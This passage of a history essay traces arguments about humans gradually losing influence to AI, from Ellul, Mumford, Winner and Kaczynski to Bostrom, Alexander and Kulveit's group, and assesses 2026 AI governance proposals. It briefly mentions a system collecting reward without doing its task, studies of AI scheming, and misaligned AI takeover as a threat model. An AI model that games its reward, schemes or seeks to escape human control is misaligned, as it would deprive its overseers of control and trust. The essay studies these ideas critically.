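The limits change the incentive most directly, but they give companies a reason to evade them. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $40,000 a year and an AI system can do the same work for $10,000. A tax of $15,000 on the system and a subsidy of $15,000 for the clerk would make the two cost the same. If the system's price fell to $1,000 and the subsidy stayed the same, the tax would have to rise to $24,000. An employer who evaded the tax would save $24,000 on every job instead of $15,000. Kulveit and colleagues say that the more value a restriction gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and think the limits' success will depend on international coordination.

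The most novel idea is the AI delegate, which would represent a person's interests faithfully and work fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. It might give people with little money an expert on their side, as Nygaard was for the metalworkers. It could also help scattered people find one another and agree on terms, which the students who wanted to leave TikTok together could not do. But people who let a delegate negotiate, vote and complain for them would hand over more of their own judgement, and they would have to trust the company that built it.

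Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that, for the last category, they lack a compelling vision of how very capable AI could fit into society while people kept meaningful influence. They hope that systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science will help. That may be reasonable, though general systems theory once raised similar hopes.

### The proposals of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, the industry should coordinate the pace of its progress, and governments should cooperate globally. ANI (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step whatever others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

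Embedded evaluators would mainly supply information. They could see problems earlier than the Office of Technology Assessment usually did, because they would be present while a model was still in training. But like that office, they would rely on the people whose work they examined to give them access. They would change the incentive only if someone outside the company could act on their findings, such as a regulator who could block a release or an insurer who could raise its premiums.

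Coordinating the pace would deal with competition directly, since a company that slowed down would know that its rivals were slowing down too. Anthropic's record suggests why it did not promise to slow down alone. In February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's training pauses show that a company can still stop on its own for a while, but not that it would accept falling behind for good.

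A voluntary agreement would be hard to keep even among American companies. Rivals that jointly delay their products may break competition law unless the government gives them permission. According to ETV Bharat (September 2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If Meta stayed out, the others would have to decide how big a lead they could let it gain.

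The United States and China have made a small start on the third step. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that on 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two governments, with the next exchange due by November. Both measures let the governments exchange information and could lead to limits later, but they don't yet require either country to give anything up.

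On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit (September 2026). Gizmodo (October 2026) reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

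The accord brings in Meta, but it covers how each company supervises itself, and a company could satisfy an auditor while racing its rivals. Auditors may also hesitate to upset the clients who pay them. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron for years before the company collapsed in 2001, and the law did require those audits.

Compulsory rules for every developer would do more to change the incentive. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters (September 2026). But on the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. New York State's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and repeat violators can be fined up to $3 million. OpenAI reported revenue at a rate of over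 $20 billion a year for 2025, which is more than $3 million every hour and a half.

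## Why AI risk writers rediscovered these arguments

Most of the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues suggest have precedents, but their paper cites no work on technology assessment or the Scandinavian unions, and it doesn't cite Ellul, Mumford or Winner. The reference list in the January 2025 version has 70 entries, and only three are older than 1980: a chapter on economic growth by Nicholas Kaldor (1961), Marshall McLuhan's *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) and Elizabeth Eisenstein's history of the printing press (1979).

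The list includes work from outside AI research, such as the sociologist Anthony Giddens on how people shape the social systems they live in, Charles Tilly on the growth of states, and Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism. It also includes McLuhan, who was writing about how media change society in the same years as Ellul and Mumford. So Kulveit and colleagues did look for social theory, but they found different books from those by Ellul and Mumford.

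The absence of an earlier theorist's name is weak evidence of independent rediscovery, since writers can pick up an idea without knowing where it started. Tracing where the newer arguments came from is more informative.

### The sources of the newer arguments

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about a single machine that outwits everyone, but in one chapter Bostrom considers what would happen if many AI systems competed. He relied heavily on economics there, especially Robin Hanson's work on a world in which companies could copy human minds as software. He used American horses as one illustration. Carriages and ploughs, which horses pulled, at first made horses more valuable. Then cars and tractors replaced them, and the number of horses fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million in the early 1950s. Thinking about wages led Bostrom to the importance of being needed,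 which Mumford had already recognized by thinking about disobedience.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published *Meditations on Moloch* the same year. Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrificed children, and the poet Allen Ginsberg had used the name for whatever was destroying people in modern America. Alexander asked what could be causing this destruction if nobody wanted it, and his answer was competition.

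In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake and each could earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, every farm earns $700. But if one owner switches off his filter, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. The next owner also gains $299 by switching off, no matter how many already have, so the owners keep switching off until every farm earns nothing.

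Alexander generalised from such cases that when people compete for one thing, anyone who sacrifices another value to get more of it gains an advantage, and the rest have to copy them or lose. He also listed what had kept this process in check so far, including that companies and politicians win partly by pleasing customers and voters. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about institutions that need people. Alexander drew on Bostrom and Hanson, and argued with Nick Land, a philosopher who welcomed the prospect of capitalism outgrowing humanity. His remedy was a superintelligent AI with human values, powerful enough to end the competition, which is the type of proposal Ellul had dismissed as more technique.

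In his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch used the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out each step. Suppose the director of a delivery company refuses to let AI set its prices. Her shareholders may replace her, or a rival may take her customers, and either way an AI system ends up setting the price that most customers pay. Critch's definition sharpens Winner's 1977 claim that whoever controlled large technical systems would have to take roughly the same steps. Critch credited Thomas Krendl Gilbert, an interdisciplinary researcher at Berkeley, with input on the concept, so some social theory may have reached him in conversation.

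AI risk writers also duplicated one another, producing two names for the same idea within about two years. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written in collaboration with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, says in a footnote that Critch's concept is essentially the same as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective.

Hendrycks took the core of his 2023 paper from evolutionary biology. To explain why selection does not always reward selfishness, he turned to reciprocity, kinship and institutions. Neither he nor Bostrom, Alexander or Critch built an argument on Ellul, Mumford or Winner. They did not need to, because economics, game theory and evolutionary theory already describe competition well.

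The two groups did share some older reading. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of dominant machines to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, and Mumford discussed Wiener's warnings in *The Pentagon of Power*. Both groups may partly be repeating Wiener when they worry about machines that outdo their makers.

### From Winner to gradual disempowerment

Dafoe is one link between the two bodies of thought. Like Winner, he took his doctorate in political science at Berkeley, and he discussed Winner's work in his 2015 article. The essay on structural risk that he and Remco Zwetsloot published in 2019 doesn't mention any of the older critics. They wanted social scientists and historians to join discussions of AI policy because many in those fields spend their careers studying how bad outcomes happen without anyone intending them. They added that most social scientists outside economics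 had been slow to pay attention to AI.

By 2023 the idea had become part of the field's basic training, but few people seemed to know its history. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI professor David Krueger (2023) objected to dividing risks into accidents and misuse, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had. A commenter asked where the word "structural" came from. The answer, from another commenter called "mic", went back only four years, to the 2019 essay where mic had come across the word. That essay was on the curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course for newcomers to AI safety.

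The discussion also repeated an old disagreement about blame. Krueger thought the word "accident" let developers off too lightly. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people do blame Boeing for the accidents of its 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, though he still thought the term "structural risk" often described reality better. Melman had objected to talk of runaway weapons systems for much the same reason as Shah, and Winner had answered him in 1977.

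Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses Dafoe's article in a single sentence about economic and military competition, the part of the article that was Dafoe's own contribution. The paper does not mention reverse adaptation, Winner's most original idea. It does descend from Winner's work, but it contains hardly anything specific to him.

According to The Society Pages, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, credited Winner's *Autonomous Technology* as a key influence on his own book about technology, in which he never mentioned Ellul. But Kelly was enthusiastic about technology and saw it as an extension of human evolution, so he passed on the idea that technology has a direction but left out most of the alarm.

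### From Ellul to Bill Joy

The other line of inheritance runs through Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who sent or planted bombs that killed three people and injured 23 others between 1978 and 1995. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* published his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in 1995 under the threat of more bombs. The political theorist Sean Fleming traced its main ideas to Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman, and found that Kaczynski had not read Mumford when he submitted it. Ellul, who died in 1994, held an ethic of non-power that was opposed to such violence.

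Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with their machines, quoted the manifesto in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read part of the book before it came out. The quoted passage troubled him more than anything else in it, and he only learned that Kaczynski had written it when he turned the page. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy still saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

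The passage assumes that machines can do everything better than people, and then considers two cases. In the first, people leave more and more decisions to machines because the results are better, though nobody means to hand over power and the machines don't seize it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complicated for any human being to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. It might kill everybody else, use propaganda to lower the birth rate until they died out, or keep them healthy and occupied with hobbies, with the status of domestic animals.

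Judged by outcome and mechanism, this passage anticipates the argument of Kulveit and colleagues more fully than anything in Ellul, who expected people to go on steering the machines. It describes how people could lose control without a revolt, and how they lose their protection when nobody needs their labour. It leaves out competition, since people in the passage adopt machine decisions because they work better, not because a rival would otherwise beat them. The argument has to be judged on its own merits, and its quality does not excuse the killings.

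Joy found something even closer to absolute disempowerment in *Robot*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after stronger competitors arrived from the north. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output. Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the same process. Moravec did not object to technology, and he regarded robots as humanity's successors.

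The argument about dependence then disappeared from the discussion. Joy was more worried about robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that could copy themselves, and about what a few people might do with them. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had seized on the Kaczynski quotation, although Joy's main concern was self-replication. Kurzweil, though more optimistic than Joy, sounded more like Ellul when he replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable. He said they needed ethical guidelines and oversight.

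When some people told Joy that experts had written about all this before, he asked whether that writing had reached anyone. The Kaczynski passage he quoted kept circulating, but under Joy's and Kaczynski's names, without mention of Ellul. *Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013), an undergraduate essay from Delhi, quotes it by way of Joy in a footnote just after references to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't cite Joy, Kaczynski or Ellul.

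### Five explanations

The rejection of determinism in STS is unlikely to be the main reason AI risk writers overlooked Ellul and Winner. It may well have steered students in the field away from both, but the AI risk writers of 2014 took little from STS, so its low opinion of Ellul can hardly have put them off. The rejection does help to explain why nobody corrected these writers. The scholars best placed to recognise the argument had spent about thirty years treating it as a mistake, and Dafoe, who tried to revive it, was a political scientist.

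The backgrounds of the field's founders explain more, since the early texts draw on what their authors already knew. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and says that effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with given resources, heavily influenced its course. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) mentions long-standing concern about a "technological singularity". Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to promote using technology to enhance human beings.

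Joy's account of his own reading fits this explanation too. He grew up on Robert Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and *Star Trek*, and he says he is not a Luddite. People who hope technology will give them longer lives are unlikely to start by reading *The Technological Society*. But Kelly was at least as hopeful and read Winner closely, so optimism didn't always keep people from reading the critics. The explanation also works less well for Kulveit and colleagues, who knew they needed history and sociology but still didn't cite the critics.

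A third possibility is that early AI risk writers had no use for social theory because they were thinking about a single machine. If so, they should have come to structural arguments late and drawn on social science when they did. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), which Gilbert co-wrote, says the field's distinctive danger was an intelligent agent beyond its designer's control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set much of the technical agenda, listed five problems, such as a system that finds a way to collect its reward without doing the task. All five concern how a system behaves rather than the companies that compete to sell it. Many of the 17 experts interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) still named a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat.

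*AI safety on whose terms?*, an article in *Science*, also called the technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Writers did draw on social science once they moved beyond single agents, as the references to Tilly and Giddens show. But Alexander and Bostrom used economics and evolution to write about many competing agents as early as 2014. The focus on single agents therefore explains why the structural argument took so long to develop, but not why people chose the sources they did.

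The old books may also have been of little use. The Society Pages quotes even Winner, one of Ellul's staunchest defenders, describing *The Technological Society* as "a wholesale catalog of assertions and illustrations buzzing around a particular point". Dafoe felt the need to supply a mechanism of his own, and Kaczynski's passage, which spread furthest, sets out its steps in order. But Winner's five patterns of reverse adaptation are usable too, and they hardly spread at all. This explanation also covers only the few writers who read the books.

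The last explanation is that AI safety researchers and critical scholars distrusted each other. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community maintains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They describe a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge that people often present as the opponent of AI ethics, the field concerned with AI's present harms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the main risk Ahmed and colleagues found as an intellectual monoculture sustained by close networks and shared jargon.

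People on both sides have described the distrust. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Krueger says that until recently most academics wrote off AI alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work internally, compares academics' suspicion to how one feels about somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much AI safety research.) According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors of the journal issue that carried Ahmed's paper thought a small group of rich industrialists constrained what computer scientists could say in their own publications.

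Members of the existential-risk community who criticised it sometimes suffered for it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised its research methods, and in *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that the two of them had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether they should publish and whether funders might turn against them and their institutions. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a critique from outside the community, argued that longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority, is inherently uncritical of existing political and economic institutions. If that is right, the field had a motive to avoid authors who criticised those institutions. But Alexander's long attack on what competition does to institutions became one of the community's favourite essays.

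Distrust also can't explain how the omission began, because the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics became bitter only around 2020, several years after *Superintelligence* and *Meditations on Moloch*. It is a better explanation for why the omission lasted.

Rediscovery also happens without such a quarrel. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, a neighbouring technical field, are frustrated with newcomers to AI safety who "rediscover" existing methods. A group of researchers has also warned that studies of scheming by AI systems could repeat mistakes that scientists made fifty years ago when they tried to teach apes language. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers gave him for not publishing at ordinary conferences, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo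 Research, says that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, and people who feel that way have little reason to look for a French book from 1954.

This ordinary insularity and the founders' backgrounds explain most of the evidence. Neither explanation assumes that anyone read the older critics and rejected them.

### What independent agreement is worth

When two groups reach the same conclusion separately, it is natural to take it more seriously, though their agreement counts for less if both could have been wrong for the same reason.

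Suppose a thesis about modern institutions is as likely to be true as false, and a group of careful observers would believe it 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 40 per cent if it were false. If one group believes it, the probability that it is true rises to two-thirds. If a second such group also believes it, and makes its mistakes independently of the first, the probability rises to 80 per cent, because both groups would believe a true thesis 64 per cent of the time and a false one only 16 per cent of the time.

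Now suppose the mistakes have a common source. When the thesis is false, there is a 50 per cent chance that large organisations look out of control anyway. If they do, each group has an 80 per cent chance of being misled. If they don't, neither group is misled. One group on its own still believes a false thesis 40 per cent of the time, but both groups now believe it 32 per cent of the time, because the same appearance can mislead both. The probability that the thesis is true is then two-thirds, the same as after hearing from one group, so the second group's agreement adds no evidence even though it never read the first group's work.

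Ellul, Mumford and the AI risk writers all looked at large companies, advertising, bureaucracies and arms races, so their agreement that such things seem to run by themselves is weak evidence. Their agreement on the claim that moral restraint loses is stronger evidence, because they used different methods. Ellul concluded from history that moral restraint loses to technique, but he had no model of why. Alexander reached a similar conclusion from game theory, using a fish farm example whose arithmetic readers can check. A flaw in Ellul's reading of history would not affect that arithmetic.

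The match is still easy to overrate. Hundreds of authors wrote about technology and society in the twentieth century, and people interested in AI naturally remember the ones who sound prophetic. Many others predicted the opposite, that machines would free people from work and strengthen democracy.

The older theorists and the AI risk writers mostly disagree about whether large systems will continue to need people, the question that matters most to Kulveit and colleagues. Ellul thought such systems would keep their human parts, and Mumford wavered. The older books therefore offer very little support for the claim that people will lose influence because nobody needs them. That claim has to rest on evidence about what AI can do and what it costs.

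### What starting again cost and gained

Winner's question in *Autonomous Technology* about where people's wants come from was probably the most serious loss. Kulveit and colleagues measure alignment by what people want, so an economy could count as better aligned if it taught its customers to want whatever it already produced. They are aware of the problem, since they worry about AI's influence on culture, but their definition doesn't account for it.

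The newer writers also had to answer old objections without earlier replies to draw on. Examples include Shah's doubt about the word "structural" and Jedlička's charge of determinism, which STS scholars had been making against Ellul's followers for decades. Dafoe's article contained a reply to the determinism charge, but a one-sentence summary doesn't prepare anyone to give it.

But starting again had advantages. Economists and computer scientists have to say who gains from each step and by how much, and don't usually write that technique "requires" something. This makes it easier to see where an argument could fail. Nobody had to defend Ellul's claims about planning or his certainty that small machines would change nothing. The argument also lost its association with Kaczynski, which had distracted people from Joy's point.

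The argument also found a different audience. In the 1970s, the readers of Ellul and Winner were mostly students, theologians and scholars, and few of them designed large technical systems. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a hypothetical student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence* and goes on to build language models at a technology company. They say the example closely resembles a real career path. An argument that circulates among such people is more likely to affect what gets built, although they also earn their living from building it.

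The newer writers also do not share Ellul's fatalism, which gave readers who accepted it little reason to work on a remedy. Kulveit and colleagues have no plan that would clearly work either, but they treat that as a reason for more research.
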